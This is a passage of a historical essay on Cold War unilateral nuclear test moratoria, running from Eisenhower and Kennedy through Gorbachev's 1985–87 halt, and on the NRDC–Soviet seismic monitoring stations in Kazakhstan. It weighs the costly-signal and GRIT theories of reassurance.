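The Soviets gave up little at first by halting their tests. McDonnell points out that they had just finished a test series, and the Americans were about to start one planned long before. Soviet scientists had plenty of results to study, while the Americans would have to cancel their tests or look like the side that wanted them. The CIA had expected a move of this sort for months. Eisenhower was angry. He wrote to Khrushchev on 8 April that it was peculiar to hold tests of unprecedented intensity, promise "in bold headlines" not to test again,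 and then add "in small type" that the tests might resume if the Americans went ahead with theirs.

He reasoned much as Kydd would have. The announcement would have appealed to an insincere Soviet government about as much as to a sincere one, so it resembles the 90 and 80 percent case in the invented example.

The moratorium might have hurt the Soviets more the longer it lasted. A laboratory that expects a short pause can save up ideas to test later, but a long one would have kept the Soviets behind the United States. Donald Quarles, the American deputy secretary of defense, had written on 21 March that the United States was ahead in several ways, including the explosive power of its bombs for a given weight, and that further testing would probably narrow the gap. He still concluded that a moratorium would be "to the distinct disadvantage of the United States" unless it was verified and formed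 part of a wider agreement, because it would force the Americans to abandon research programmes. McDonnell thinks the United States had more to gain from a moratorium, and is puzzled that the Soviets proposed one.

The Americans could not agree on who would gain, and in the end they acted mainly because of opinion abroad. On 30 April Dulles told Eisenhower that many foreigners saw the United States as a militaristic nation and that only concrete actions would change this. His argument did not depend on trusting the Soviets. He wrote that as long as the Americans insisted on their freedom to test, "the wide opposition to our position shields the Soviet Union from ..." to accept American proposals.

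Eisenhower went ahead with the American series in the Pacific and told the Atomic Energy Commission to add tests in case he decided on a pause. On 18 August, the last day of the series, he heard the arguments again. Quarles said the political benefits of stopping would have to outweigh the military disadvantage. James Killian, the president's science adviser, replied that a pause would favour the side that was ahead. Eisenhower said some opponents were ignoring "the question of world political position" and approved a moratorium, to begin on 31 October.

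Both countries then rushed to test while they could. The Americans held another series, partly to see how well they could tell explosions from small earthquakes using seismographs. The Soviets carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the agreed date. Eisenhower overlooked the two late tests. He thought that in the recent hurry "there had been more testing than thinking", and hoped the Soviets would now stop.

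By the time the Americans stopped testing, the Soviet halt of March had already lapsed. The two governments had agreed on a truce with a starting date, which differs from one rewarding the other's restraint. Still, the March announcement helped bring about the truce, which is awkward for the costly-signal argument. An offer that required little sacrifice led to a matching step without making Washington any more trusting, because the United States was losing public support by refusing it. Osgood's theory accounts for this better, since he counted on world opinion to put pressure on the side that received an invitation.

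The pause did little to build trust while it lasted. In January 1959 Killian reported that, judging by the autumn's tests, seismologists could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than five as they had thought. By February a State Department official, Douglas Dillon, was saying that the Americans no longer expected an acceptable treaty and that "propaganda has now moved into the ascendency". The moratorium formally expired at the end of the year, although both sides went on observing it. (More or less. Eisenhower had secretly approved experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.)

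In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviets had probably not cheated on the testing halt, because exposure would have done them too much political damage. But in May Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that the main military argument for testing was the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. A country that is cheating successfully looks just like one keeping its word, so even a halt that requires sacrifice will do little to reassure a rival that can't check it.

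After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna in June, mainly about Berlin, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question now was how to leave the test ban talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. The Soviets acted first, announcing on 30 August that they would resume testing and doing so on 1 September. According to Bunn and Holloway, the Soviets justified this by citing the tests that France had begun in 1960. The United States started a hurried underground series on 15 September.

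### Kennedy's pause in 1963

Kennedy tried a unilateral step less than two years later, and it went much better. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he praised Russian achievements, called for a "strategy of peace", and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to Osgood, Khrushchev welcomed the speech five days later and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers.

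According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, the two governments agreed within ten days of the speech to set up a hotline, and within a month and a half they completed the treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. Over the following months, each announced cuts in its military spending and production of nuclear material for weapons, without negotiating the details. They also reduced their forces in Central Europe. Bunn and Holloway report that the Soviet Union withdrew some 20,000 troops from East Germany and the United States some 14,000 from West Germany.

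The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called all this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it worked almost too well. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, quotes his explanation of why it slowed that autumn. The Soviets had begun to offer steps of their own, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood. The administration worried that public hopes were running too high, West Germany was complaining bitterly, and an election year was about to start. On this reading, the experiment slowed because of limits on what Washington was prepared to give, while Moscow was still responding. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* agrees that the strategy worked but argues that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

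Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's rules. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave a different account from Etzioni's. Bundy said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed twice in the guide to Kennedy's papers, but one copy had been mailed by a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the listings don't show that anyone read it.

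The pause was also a small sacrifice. The United States could still test underground, and it could resume atmospheric tests if the Soviets did. It had already proposed an atmospheric ban in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it as "deceptive to the world". The Cuban missile crisis, which came between that refusal and his acceptance in 1963, had frightened both leaders and may have mattered more than anything Kennedy said. On the other hand, Khrushchev gave up his long-held position within weeks of the speech, after months of stalled talks. Most likely, he already wanted an agreement and Kennedy's step made it easier for him to accept one. That would make it a success for GRIT, but not really a case of a major sacrifice changing a rival's mind.

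### Objections and replies

Supporters of one-sided steps cite 1963 so often that they may simply be picking the case that worked. Osgood more or less admits this when he calls 1963 the one exception to a run of tentative, one-off gestures and says that most experiments with GRIT took place in psychological laboratories.

Bunn and Holloway offer a partial reply, because they also look at failures. In the 1970s, President Jimmy Carter wanted Soviet concessions in return for cancelling the neutron bomb, and Moscow, which had no neutron bombs, offered to renounce them too. The successes they cite include the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, which President George H. W. Bush announced and Gorbachev matched. They also cite statistical studies of the superpowers' behaviour in which GRIT brought more cooperation than tit-for-tat. But they read the cases as showing that conditional reciprocity worked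 best, and they put both the 1958 halt and Kennedy's pause in that category. If they are right, Osgood was wrong to leave the response so open, because a rival may find it easier to reciprocate when it knows what the other side wants.

A government that would have cut its army anyway to save money has sacrificed nothing, and its rival is right not to infer much about its intentions. But the rival still faces a smaller army. American officials might have asked whether they could safely respond to Khrushchev's cut of 300,000 soldiers, whatever his reasons for it.

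In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) studied nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and found that costs to the state could not explain why Americans believed some and not others. He argues that they looked for a leader who risked his own position by going against powerful groups at home, such as the military. He concludes that the Americans misjudged the troop cut of 1956 but correctly judged a similar one in 1960. His account preserves part of the theory, since the leader still risks losing his job. It also requires the rival to know something about the other country's internal politics, which in the Soviet case were mostly secret.

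Critics also worry that a rival will take a concession as a sign of weakness and push harder. Osgood took this seriously, which is why his rules protect the nuclear deterrent and keep the first steps small. In the cases here, American officials suspected a trick more often than they sensed weakness. According to Bunn and Holloway, the Eisenhower administration thought economic conditions had forced Moscow to make the troop cuts, so it saw no need to offer anything in return.

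Supporters and critics of the strategy disagree more deeply about what keeps rivals apart. Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, was sympathetic to it but thought its supporters underestimated real conflicts of interest and the irrationality of officials under stress, and overlooked arms workers' fear of losing their jobs. Jervis, as Snyder explains, believed that misperception makes many conflicts worse but did not think that one side could cure it just by being conciliatory. A defender of GRIT can reply that small steps are a low-risk way to find out how much of a quarrel is misunderstanding. But Bidgood, drawing on the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, objects that small steps don't show how a rival will behave once the stakes rise. For example, the 1958 truce survived long arguments about inspection and then collapsed in a crisis over Berlin.

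None of these early steps was a large sacrifice for the government that took it, so they aren't evidence of what a larger one would have achieved. Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 to 1987 was a larger sacrifice, and the Reagan administration still declined to join it.

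## The Soviet test moratorium of 1985 to 1987 and the view that motives and beliefs decide

The Soviet Union set off no nuclear explosions between 6 August 1985 and 26 February 1987, a pause of 569 days. The United States kept testing throughout, even after Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors check that the Soviet test sites were inactive. American officials may have distrusted the Soviet Union too much to believe any offer it made, or they may have wanted to keep testing and would have turned down a moratorium even from a government they trusted completely. The second explanation fits the refusal better, although distrust influenced almost everything officials said about it.

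### Distrust and the wish to test

Robert Jervis, who separated cheap signals from ones that are hard to fake, also argued that people fit new information to what they already believe. An official who is sure that Soviet leaders are hostile can put any concession down to propaganda or weakness, and never has to change his mind. The political scientist Deborah Larson applied this kind of psychology to the Cold War and argued that mistrust had cost Washington and Moscow agreements that both would have preferred to no agreement. Keren Yarhi-Milo, another political scientist, found that people in the same government judge a rival by different evidence. In her account, leaders lean on their own impressions of the people they meet, while intelligence agencies watch the rival's weapons. (Her name is on the declassification sheets in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* file, a White House folder on testing,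 next to the request that opened it.)

Mistrust can only be to blame, on Larson's argument, if both governments wanted the agreement in the first place. A simple rule shows why. A government should join a mutual halt in testing only if

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*C* > *T*

where *p* is its belief that the rival will keep its word, *H* is what the halt is worth if the rival does, *C* is what it is worth if the rival cheats, and *T* is what it is worth to carry on testing.

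Suppose *H* is 10, *C* is −20 and *T* is 4 (the numbers are invented). The government should join if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival is honest. If inspectors would catch a cheat early, *C* might improve to −5, and the threshold would then fall to 60 percent. But if *T* is 12, the government should refuse even when it is certain that the rival is honest, because an honest halt is worth only 10.

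How American officials responded once the Soviet Union offered inspections helps show their motives. If they were mainly worried about cheating, they should have become more interested in a halt to testing, or explained why the inspections were not good enough. If they wanted to test, their answer should have stayed the same.

### Two offers on one day

Moscow released Gorbachev's statement on the evening of 29 July 1985. On the same day, the White House announced its unconditional invitation to measure an American test in Nevada. The State Department told its embassies that the invitation was not a reply to the moratorium. Matlock (1985), in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, supports this by showing that the department was already working on the invitation by 18 July. But Moscow had been proposing a moratorium since April, so Washington had had plenty of time to think of an alternative.

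Reagan made the offer without conditions, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts about it. In a June memo in the Reagan Library file, they stood by their view that the Soviets should open a site in return and that the two sides should agree on equipment beforehand. They warned that if the Soviets accepted, the United States might have to keep out instruments that could gather intelligence, and the Soviets could then accuse it of "bad faith". They also thought Soviet experts might measure a test and then announce that the visit had only confirmed what they could tell from home.

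On 30 July, the American embassy in Moscow reported that the moratorium looked like a "public relations effort" timed for the tenth anniversary of the Helsinki Accords, the fortieth of Hiroshima, and a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The diplomats listed it with earlier Soviet gestures, such as the 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first and the 1983 halt to launches of anti-satellite weapons. They were surely right about the timing, but a sincere government would also have wanted to use those dates.

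The publicity worked. According to Time's *Disarming Tiff*, critics in the United States and abroad were still questioning the "brisk refusal" two weeks later, and the Soviets had meanwhile offered, for the first time, to let international experts inspect two civilian reactors.

### Why Washington refused

State Department officials told embassies that Soviet moratoria "invariably are self-serving, designed to lock in areas of Soviet advantage". Their main example was the testing pause that ended in 1961, after the Soviets had secretly prepared a huge test series. They also said that Moscow had declared a halt to deploying medium-range missiles in October 1983 and again in the spring of 1985, but had kept deploying them.

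The officials were also suspicious of the timing, because American instruments had detected several Soviet tests in the previous week. They concluded that the Soviets had hurried their tests so that they could pause for five months "without real cost to Soviet programs" and then resume quickly. Eisenhower had made much the same objection in 1958, and it was reasonable in July 1985. It became less reasonable each time the Soviets extended the pause, which eventually lasted nearly four times as long as the original five months.

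They also thought that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The evidence was weaker than it sounded. According to the Office of the Historian's *215. National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret order Reagan signed in early 1987, the government was still reviewing its methods for estimating Soviet yields. The finding of a "likely violation" would stand in the meantime, and Reagan expected the new studies to provide only "a somewhat improved basis" for judging. Lewis (2007), in *Seismology, Schmeizology*, recalls that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, nevertheless spoke of "significant evidence" that the Soviets had gone over the limit. Lewis plainly dislikes Perle and relies on the seismologist Lynn Sykes, who had taken the other side in the dispute. But Sykes later checked his estimates against the joint measurements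 of 1988, which supported them.

The administration also accused the Soviets of breaking the 1963 treaty with underground tests that, according to the directive, leaked radioactive material across the Soviet border. The leaks were a breach, but they are a sign of carelessness more than of secret testing.

Finally, the State Department wrote that the United States needed its own tests. It said that Soviet weapons were improving and that American testing was "necessary to ensure the continued credibility and effectiveness" of the deterrent. This argument did not depend on whether the Soviets would keep their promise not to test.

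The cable contains evidence both that Washington had a fixed image of the Soviet Union and that it wanted to test. The word "invariably" supports the first reading because it leaves no room for a sincere moratorium. The reasons given in July 1985 cannot settle whether the image or the wish to test mattered more, because Washington had no need to choose between them.

### What changed when Gorbachev offered inspection

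Gorbachev made the choice harder on 5 December 1985, when he wrote privately to Reagan. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* describes his proposal, which *Pravda* made public later that month. Six non-aligned countries, including India, Sweden and Mexico, would install seismic instruments on their own territory. If the readings left any "ambiguities", American inspectors could visit the Soviet test sites. The proposal was conditional on the United States first joining the moratorium, which the Soviet Union had begun unilaterally.

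American officials disagreed about what the Soviet offer meant. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the Soviets had "heeded our concerns". An unnamed White House official called it part of a "P.R. effort to play the good-guy role", and others repeated that the Soviets had stopped testing only because they had finished a round of tests. Another official complained, fairly, that the Soviets had not said what equipment they would allow. Larry Speakes, the president's spokesman, was annoyed that Gorbachev was getting credit for Reagan's idea, and said the United States had offered the Soviets access to its Nevada test site but they "never showed".

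They agreed on the answer. According to the Reagan Library, the White House's statement of 19 December called verification an issue "quite separate from that of a moratorium". It said that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, they would have to test them.

Time reported that the inspection offer persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal even to discuss a test ban, and that he wrote back suggesting a meeting of experts on verification. But it also reported that he did not want a total ban even if the two sides could verify it, and that the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories would fight one. At the end of December the United States exploded a device called Goldstone under the Nevada desert to find out whether a nuclear blast could power an X-ray beam strong enough to destroy a missile. The experiment was part of research for the Strategic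 Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, and a test ban would have ended such experiments. Time suspected that this was why the Soviets had become flexible about inspection.

Gorbachev replied to Reagan's letter on 14 January 1986 (National Security Archive, 1986). By his summary, Reagan had argued that tests kept American weapons safe, reliable and effective. Gorbachev asked which would make both countries safer, stopping tests or continuing them, but did not dispute that they were useful. He extended the moratorium by three months to give Washington time to decide. He was ready to go as far as on-site inspection, but only for verification of a halt to explosions "and not of anything else".

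American officials had already cited the need to test in July 1985, in the middle of a longer list of objections, and they relied on it more heavily after December. Inspection addressed their doubts about cheating but not the need to test, which was their main reason for refusing.

They did not entirely drop the old arguments. On 7 March 1986 Reagan wrote to Rajiv Gandhi, the Indian prime minister and one of the six leaders who had offered to help monitor a halt to testing. In the letter, also at the National Security Archive (1986), he quoted Kennedy's vow after 1961 "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium", although Gorbachev had by then twice offered an inspected one. Reagan may have meant that he did not believe the offer, but he did not say so, and he told Gandhi that testing would "continue to be required".

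Reagan gave his conditions for a complete ban in a letter the same day to Senate Republican leader Robert Dole (Reagan Library, 1986). He wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, better verification, a more even balance of conventional forces, and a world in which deterrence mattered less. The Soviets could have met the verification condition fairly soon, but the others would have taken years, and openness at a test site would not have met them.

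### The invitation to see CORRTEX

In mid-March Gorbachev promised the six non-aligned leaders that the Soviet Union would not test until the next American explosion, even after the extension ran out on 31 March. On 14 March Reagan invited Soviet scientists to Nevada in the third week of April to examine an American measuring system called CORRTEX and to monitor a planned weapons test (Reagan Library, 1986).

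CORRTEX works close to the explosion, so it avoids the guesswork about rock that made distant seismic readings uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests* quotes an official's description of the method. Technicians lay a cable in the hole where the bomb will explode and time a weak electrical pulse as it travels down the cable and back. The explosion destroys part of the cable, so later pulses travel a shorter distance. From the timings, scientists can work out how the shock wave spread through the rock and calculate the yield. The official said the Americans had checked the method in at least 100 tests since the mid-1970s.

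Reagan's offer was more specific than the one of July 1985. He sent Gorbachev a technical description of CORRTEX and said that if they could agree on a verification system that used it, he would move towards ratifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. In his letter to Dole, he counted six earlier approaches to the Soviets since 1983 and said that none had received a constructive answer. Moscow was ignoring American offers of openness while complaining that Washington ignored Soviet ones.

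Each government offered inspections suited to the testing policy it wanted. CORRTEX measures the size of an explosion, so it can help enforce a limit of 150 kilotons but would have nothing to measure under a complete ban. Gorbachev's inspectors would have confirmed that no tests were taking place, which would not have helped in checking a limit. If Soviet scientists had gone to Nevada in April, they would have attended the kind of test that Gorbachev was asking Reagan to cancel. Gorbachev was still sarcastic about the invitation in August, when he told Soviet viewers that the Americans carried on testing and had invited the Soviets to Nevada "to see how it is done".

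On 29 March Gorbachev went on television to propose a special summit in Europe on a test ban. The White House replied tartly that it had "taken note" of the speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects Soviet Talks on Test Ban*. In the full text of the reply, at the Reagan Library (1986), the White House repeated the CORRTEX offer and again refused a moratorium, saying that deterrence required "a moderate level of nuclear testing".

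Experts from both countries did finally meet in Geneva, from 25 July to 1 August. Reagan (1986), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Study on Soviet-United States Nuclear Testing Cooperation*, says the Americans presented improvements to the verification of existing treaties and heard the Soviet views. A Soviet spokesman complained afterwards that the Americans would not discuss "the essence of the matter", by which he meant a ban. The talks were therefore a small success for both offers of inspection and a failure for the moratorium. (CORRTEX had a longer future, since the two governments used it in their joint tests two years later.)

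### Signs that the pause was costing something

The United States kept testing in the spring, but the Soviets did not resume testing in response. On 14 May, in a television address about the Chernobyl disaster, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 6 August. On 18 August he asked Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit that year and extended the moratorium again, to 1 January 1987. By his count, the United States had carried out 18 tests during the first year of the Soviet pause, three of them unannounced.

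Two days later, American government analysts who monitored foreign media assessed the speech in a confidential report, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file. They thought Gorbachev had "designed" the extension "primarily to play to West European and U.S. critics" of Reagan's refusal, to put more pressure on him. They also saw unusual efforts to persuade the Soviet public. Gorbachev had mentioned letters from citizens who worried that the pause was dangerous. The day after the speech, the party summoned senior media and propaganda officials to a meeting, and the leaders who attended mostly dealt with domestic affairs.

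The analysts had noticed signs of military unease as well:

- In June General Nikolai Chervov, the general staff's arms control spokesman, said that a country which stops testing while its rival continues "falls significantly behind".
- In May the commentator Alexander Bovin praised the latest extension on Soviet television but was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it".

Soviet officials may have made such remarks partly for foreign audiences, since a sacrifice looks more impressive if generals complain about it. But the analysts took the remarks seriously. They concluded that the decision might have been controversial and that Gorbachev could be facing pressure to resume testing. The same report therefore described the extension as a publicity campaign and as a political risk for Gorbachev, and it could have been both.

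This fits poorly with the idea that sacrifice persuades. American analysts had evidence that the pause was hurting Gorbachev at home, the sort of evidence Bowen thinks American officials looked for, but it made no visible difference to policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes the State Department's response on the day of the speech, that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". The White House considered a mutual halt a bad bargain, so it had little reason to care how much the Soviets had sacrificed for theirs.

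Public pressure did not work as it had in 1958 either. In mid-December 1985, 46 senators, 12 of them Republicans, urged Reagan to resume talks on a test ban. The House voted for such talks in February 1986, as the Senate had earlier. European allies were uneasy about American opposition to a ban. But Reagan's spokesman said the Soviets were catching up, whereas some of Eisenhower's advisers had thought the United States was ahead.

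### One plan, several readings

People in the same government read the abolition plan of January 1986 differently. In the letter that extended the moratorium, Gorbachev proposed to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999, in three stages. The two superpowers would first halve the weapons that could reach each other's territory, scrap their medium-range missiles in Europe, stop testing and give up space weapons. Britain, France and China would join in the second stage, and the third would eliminate the last weapons. Inspectors would check the destruction of the weapons on site. Gorbachev made the plan public the next day, without waiting for an answer.

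According to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), Adelman told Reagan the proposal was "largely propaganda" that used the president's own vision of a nuclear-free world as bait to stop SDI. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger agreed and wanted no new American proposals. Secretary of State George Shultz saw an opportunity and told his arms control staff that the president thought abolition "a hell of a good idea". Reagan first asked why they should wait until 2000. He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

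Reagan was less trusting than his diary suggests. On 3 February, according to the Office of the Historian's *127. Editorial Note*, he told his advisers that they needed to "make the Soviets expose the fact that they are not really serious". That evening he wrote in his diary that some of them had wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt and he had said no: "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them." The two remarks are compatible, because he doubted the Soviets, or at least told his sceptical advisers that he did, and was willing to test them by negotiating. Gorbachev suggested the same test to visiting congressmen in April, asking "why not catch Gorbachev at his word".

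The sceptics were partly right about where the plan came from. The Soviet officers and diplomats who drafted it thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a good negotiating position and a propaganda victory. Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, reasoned that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union would still have its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev, according to his spokesman Andrei Grachev, thought Reagan might say yes. He also used the plan to trap his own generals into supporting deep cuts. So the question of whether the offer was sincere may not have had a single answer, even in Moscow.

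The advisers settled on a compromise, and on 22 February Reagan told Gorbachev that the proposals were "significant and positive". He responded in detail to only one part of them, the removal of medium-range missiles, which the United States already wanted and had proposed in 1981. The two governments signed a treaty on this in December 1987.

Comparing Weinberger with Reagan separates distrust from the wish to test more clearly than the moratorium alone does. The two men read Gorbachev differently, and Reagan shared Gorbachev's hope of eliminating nuclear weapons. In June Reagan told officials to take Soviet arms proposals seriously, according to the Office of the Historian's *115. Editorial Note*. His warmer view of Gorbachev changed what he was willing to discuss, but he refused the moratorium as firmly in the summer of 1986 as he had the year before.

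### How far distrust lay behind the need to test

A defender of the mistrust theory can answer that the need for tests came from distrust. Reagan told Dole that testing let the United States respond to the Soviet build-up. If he had believed the Soviets were peaceful, he would have worried less about deterring them and might have valued testing less. In the rule above, distrust would then raise *T* as well as lower *p*.

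This is a good objection, and the documents cannot fully answer it. But it concerns a much broader kind of distrust than the fear of secret tests. Inspectors in Kazakhstan could have shown that the Soviet Union was keeping its moratorium, but not that it would never threaten West Germany. The laboratories also had reasons to test that depended less on Soviet intentions, such as checking that old warheads were safe. In a later letter held by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev called the reliability argument "untenable" because weapons could be checked without exploding them. Better relations would not have settled this technical dispute.

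The inspection offer was also an imperfect test of American motives. It was vague and applied only if the United States stopped testing first, so a suspicious official could say that the Soviets had not yet opened anything. Gorbachev answered that objection in August 1986 by pointing to the American instruments he had allowed near the Semipalatinsk test site. The White House still did not ask what inspection of a halt would involve. Its experts had gone to Geneva with plans for monitoring continued tests by both countries.

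In December the Soviet government announced that its moratorium would end, but said it would stop testing again "on any day of any month" if the United States did the same. It also offered to start with limits on the number and size of tests. Albert Brashear, a White House spokesman, answered that nuclear weapons would remain a key part of the American deterrent and that whether the Soviets resumed testing was "their business" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

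## American seismologists near Semipalatinsk and the view that outsiders can open the way

In July 1986, while the White House was still refusing to join the moratorium, a group of American scientists began seismic monitoring on the Kazakh steppe to check whether the Soviet Union was observing it. Their success is the best evidence for the view that people outside government can accept an offer their government has rejected, and so produce findings that officials and legislators have to address.

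### Why outsiders might succeed

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, made the fullest case for this view in *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book about scientists and doctors who campaigned across the Cold War divide. He argued that these campaigners influenced Soviet policy through people who could reach the top leaders. Foreigners had difficulty getting a hearing in the Soviet system, but a leader who liked an idea could act on it quickly. In the United States anyone could lobby Congress or call a newspaper, but many more people could block a change.

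The Americans gained access through Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev. In October 1985, two months into the moratorium, he met the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested inviting a credible third party to check that the Soviets were not testing. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019) describes how von Hippel found three candidates. An international network of legislators dropped out because it could not monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined. A seismologist at the US Geological Survey dropped out because the Reagan administration would not let his agency take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had neither problem but had no seismologists.

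The administration's refusal had therefore left a gap that only a private group could fill. A sceptic could still give Gorbachev most of the credit. Velikhov had advised Soviet leaders since Brezhnev's time and had been meeting American scientists since the early 1980s, but no foreign instruments went near the test site until Gorbachev had stopped testing and promised inspection. The scientists seem to have needed a willing leader, and they gave him a way to act without waiting for Reagan. Amramina and Pilipenko, citing later work by Barth, similarly describe the project as Gorbachev's chance to show Washington that he was serious about arms control.

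### The agreement of 28 May 1986

In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran, the NRDC physicist who proposed the project, recalls that he began by trying to work out how many secret tests the United States had carried out. He realised that seismometers outside the Nevada test site could pick up even small explosions, but thought nobody would pay for a project that seemed to favour the Soviets. A colleague suggested monitoring in both countries.

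In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them over lunch to Vitaly Churkin, a young Soviet diplomat in Washington. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium, which in effect killed the idea.

Cochran had better luck with scientists. Von Hippel saw Velikhov in Moscow in April, and Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop the next month. Cochran presented his plan there. Velikhov then sent the Americans to Leningrad for a couple of days while he looked for support. When they came back, he told them to work with his staff that afternoon on an agreement they could all sign at seven. Adrian DeWind, a New York lawyer who chaired the NRDC's board, signed for the American side.

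The agreement gave them a month to start. According to Cochran, the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in just over a week. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, recruited a team from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego. They reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they did not have permission to go further.

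Velikhov was in hospital, so Cochran negotiated with another member of the Academy. They wrote in a memorandum that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". This reassured Soviet officials enough to let the team travel, and on 9 July it opened the first station near Karkaralinsk. The concession did the Americans no harm while the Soviets were not testing, but it became a serious drawback when testing resumed the following February.

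### Who gave permission in Moscow

The participants disagree about how much authority Velikhov had. In 1987 Cochran said that Velikhov had obtained the government's approval for the basic idea before signing, but in an interview with Columbia University almost forty years later, he said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who attended the workshop, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. But von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, write that Velikhov sought official approval over the weekend before he signed.

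Velikhov gave Spencer his own version in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*. He had talked to Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, beforehand, but permission came only later. He then attended a tense Politburo meeting that began with a discussion of the Chernobyl disaster. Its members said the seismic project needed more study, although by his account the Americans were already in Kazakhstan. The defence ministry thought the stations were too close to the test site and spoke of "high treason". Others objected that the Americans were offering nothing equivalent. Velikhov considered this irrelevant, because the project was meant to put pressure on the American government and would do so even without stations in Nevada.

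After everyone else had left, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do. Gorbachev told him to "follow the discussion", and Velikhov took this to mean he was free to continue. Velikhov told von Hippel a livelier version, in which Gorbachev suggested stopping and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

According to the written record, the party's Central Committee passed a resolution backing the stations on 9 July, the day the first one opened. The Politburo argument came either before that, when the Americans had probably got no further than Moscow, or afterwards, in which case Gorbachev was having doubts about something his party had already approved. Either way, a few reformers had moved faster than the ministries, and Gorbachev did not stop them. This supports Evangelista's claim that access to the leader mattered most, but it also means the project depended heavily on one well-connected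 man who was willing to take risks.

The Soviets could agree more easily because they were not giving away much. The Americans could not enter the test site, and under the July memorandum they would learn little about Soviet weapons. The episode is therefore consistent with the view that governments refuse openness when they would lose more than they gain, since the scientists had found an arrangement in which the losses were small.

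### Three stations on the steppe

By the end of August the two teams had stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, which formed a triangle around the test site, each about 200 kilometres from it. All three stood on granite, far from traffic and factories. The first instruments were portable surface seismometers that recorded onto battery-powered machines, most of them on loan from Scripps. American seismologists came in rotating pairs to run them with Soviet colleagues.

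Wind and machinery shake the ground surface, so the permanent instruments had to go deeper. At each station Soviet crews drilled a hole 70 to 100 metres deep and 20 centimetres wide. They built an underground vault beside it, ran in power lines and brought trailers for the staff, finishing by early November. Scripps spent more than $600,000 on new equipment, including custom-made borehole seismometers that the teams installed in early 1987. The complete stations were to record everything from vibrations of 100 cycles a second to waves that took 50 minutes to pass. The NRDC estimated its first-year costs at $2.4 million.

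The Soviet scientists were impressed. Amramina and Pilipenko quote a report in which their institute conceded that the American instruments were significantly ahead in technology and readiness for use, even though the best Soviet ones had similar specifications. The institute's engineers then improved their own digital recorder for use in Nevada.

In November 1986, while manufacturers were still building the borehole seismometers, the NRDC said that the finished stations would be able to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons. The teams were able to check this forecast in September 1987, when the Soviets set off three chemical explosions in the region, two of 10 tons and one of 20. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), the stations recorded strong signals from all three. By chance, waves from an earthquake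 south of New Zealand arrived less than a minute before those from one of the explosions. Critics had warned that the Soviets might hide a test behind an earthquake, but the seismologists could easily pick out the explosion by its higher frequencies.

The seismologists had chosen the size of the charges to imitate a hidden nuclear test. A large cavity weakens low-frequency seismic waves by a factor of about 70, so a one-kiloton test fired in one produces signals like those of an ordinary explosion of about 14 tons (1,000 divided by 70). Archambeau concluded that a one-kiloton test muffled in this way near the Soviet site would be detectable across an area of more than 3 million square kilometres.

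However, such a test is easier to detect than to identify. Mines and quarries also set off large charges, and a small bomb in a cavity produces much the same signal. Late in the decade, seismologists still disagreed about whether any network could reliably tell the two apart below one or two kilotons. Three stations were also far too few for a whole country. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that verifying a one-kiloton limit would take 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside.

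### Switched off for every Soviet test

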